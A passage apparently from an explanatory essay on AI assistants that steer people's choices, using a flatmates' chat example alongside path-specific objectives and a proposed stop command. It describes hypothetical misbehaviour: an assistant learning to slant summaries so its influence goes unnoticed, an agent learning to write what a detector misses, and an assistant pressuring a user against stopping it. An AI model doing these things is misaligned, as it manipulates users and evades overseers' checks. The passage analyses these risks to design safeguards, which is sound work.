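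$$i^* = \max\{i : -\log \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ pieces of text, $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's estimate of their probability, and $\eta$ is a limit on how surprising they can be. The assistant then learns to write up to this limit and then stop.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. This is encouraging evidence that people like assistants that leave decisions to them, but the study was small and covered only programming.

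In the flatmates' chat, a similar assistant could help Ben begin a message to Ana, then stop before he has to choose between apologising and proposing a mediator. But the method identifies decisions by how unpredictable the next words are. If the language model predicts that quarrels end in apologies, the assistant could treat an apology as routine text and write it for him. The method would then fail where a familiar storyline has the strongest influence.

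### Ignoring gains that come from changing people

Another option is to give the agent no credit for benefits it gets by changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to do this for "delicate" parts of the world. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it is hard to specify which beliefs an agent should promote, and deliberate influence can easily do harm.

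They illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains it nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short route.

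More generally, the agent scores an action $a$ by

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})]$$

where $U$ is its total reward and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is how the delicate part of the world would have developed if the agent had taken a default action $\bar{a}$. For the flatmates' assistant, the default could be silence and the delicate part could be Ben's willingness to apologise. In the earlier example, the hint raised the expected story score from 0.60 to 0.76 by making Ben more willing. A path-specific score would leave it at 0.60, so the assistant would have no incentive to give the hint.

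Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific scoring on simulated recommenders, whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed but didn't stop the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some change. Removing an incentive is therefore not enough if an agent changes people as a side effect of doing something else, or if an assistant pushes apologies out of habit.

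The calculation also requires an estimate of what Ben would have thought if the assistant had stayed silent. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't supply this estimate when effects develop over several steps, so developers would need a simulation or further assumptions. They would also have to decide which changes to ignore. If every change to Ben's beliefs counted as delicate, the assistant would have no incentive to tell him about the thin wall, which he needs to know about.

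### Why penalising visible interventions backfires

Some search-based drama managers penalise actions that players are likely to notice. For a language agent, that kind of penalty would reward concealment. Suppose the flatmates' assistant can either say openly that it hopes Ben will apologise or write a summary that quietly exaggerates his part in the quarrel. Either message raises the expected story score from 0.60 to 0.76. Ben would notice the open message as an attempt to influence him 90% of the time and the slanted summary 10% of the time, so the penalty would favour the slanted summary.

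If the developers subtract 0.2 whenever he notices, the open message scores 0.76 − 0.18 = 0.58, which is worse than silence. The slanted summary scores 0.76 − 0.02 = 0.74, so the assistant learns to slant its summaries. If the developers instead subtract one point per bit of influence, both messages lose 0.21 and score 0.55, so the assistant does better by saying nothing.

A penalty on influence applies equally to honest and slanted messages, which is too strict for an assistant that people have asked for advice. Developers could reduce the penalty when the agent has stated its aim and the facts it gives stay the same after testers change which ending it prefers. This would give the agent an incentive to disclose its aim rather than hide it.

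If a detector misses a fifth of exploitative replies, training an agent to avoid the detector's alarms could teach it to write more of the kinds it misses. Detectors are safer as an independent check, with their results kept out of the agent's reward.

### Stated aims and a right to stop

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register the commercial goals they give their assistants. An investigator could then look up the goal instead of inferring it from the conversation. A register would cover goals written into a prompt but not preferences an assistant picked up in training. For those, developers would have to publish the results of replays, such as a finding that the assistant makes apologies more common in simulated quarrels.

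A stated aim is more useful if people can act on it. Anyone in the flatmates' chat, including Ben, who didn't install the assistant, should be able to stop it from steering toward an ending and still get its help with recipes and the cleaning rota. Otherwise, he may put up with the steering to keep that help. None of the studies discussed here tested such a right, but testers could check whether it works. After Ben stops the steering, the quarrel should end in an apology about as often as it does without the assistant.

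The stop command should also bypass the language model. An assistant that handles its own stop command could pressure Ben to continue, as the companion apps pressured users to stay, by asking whether he is sure or mentioning how close he and Ana are to making up. If ordinary code handled a stop button instead, it would remove the aim from the assistant's instructions and tell everyone in the chat that it had done so. If the preference came from training, there would be no instruction to remove, so the button would have to stop the assistant from posting about the quarrel at all.
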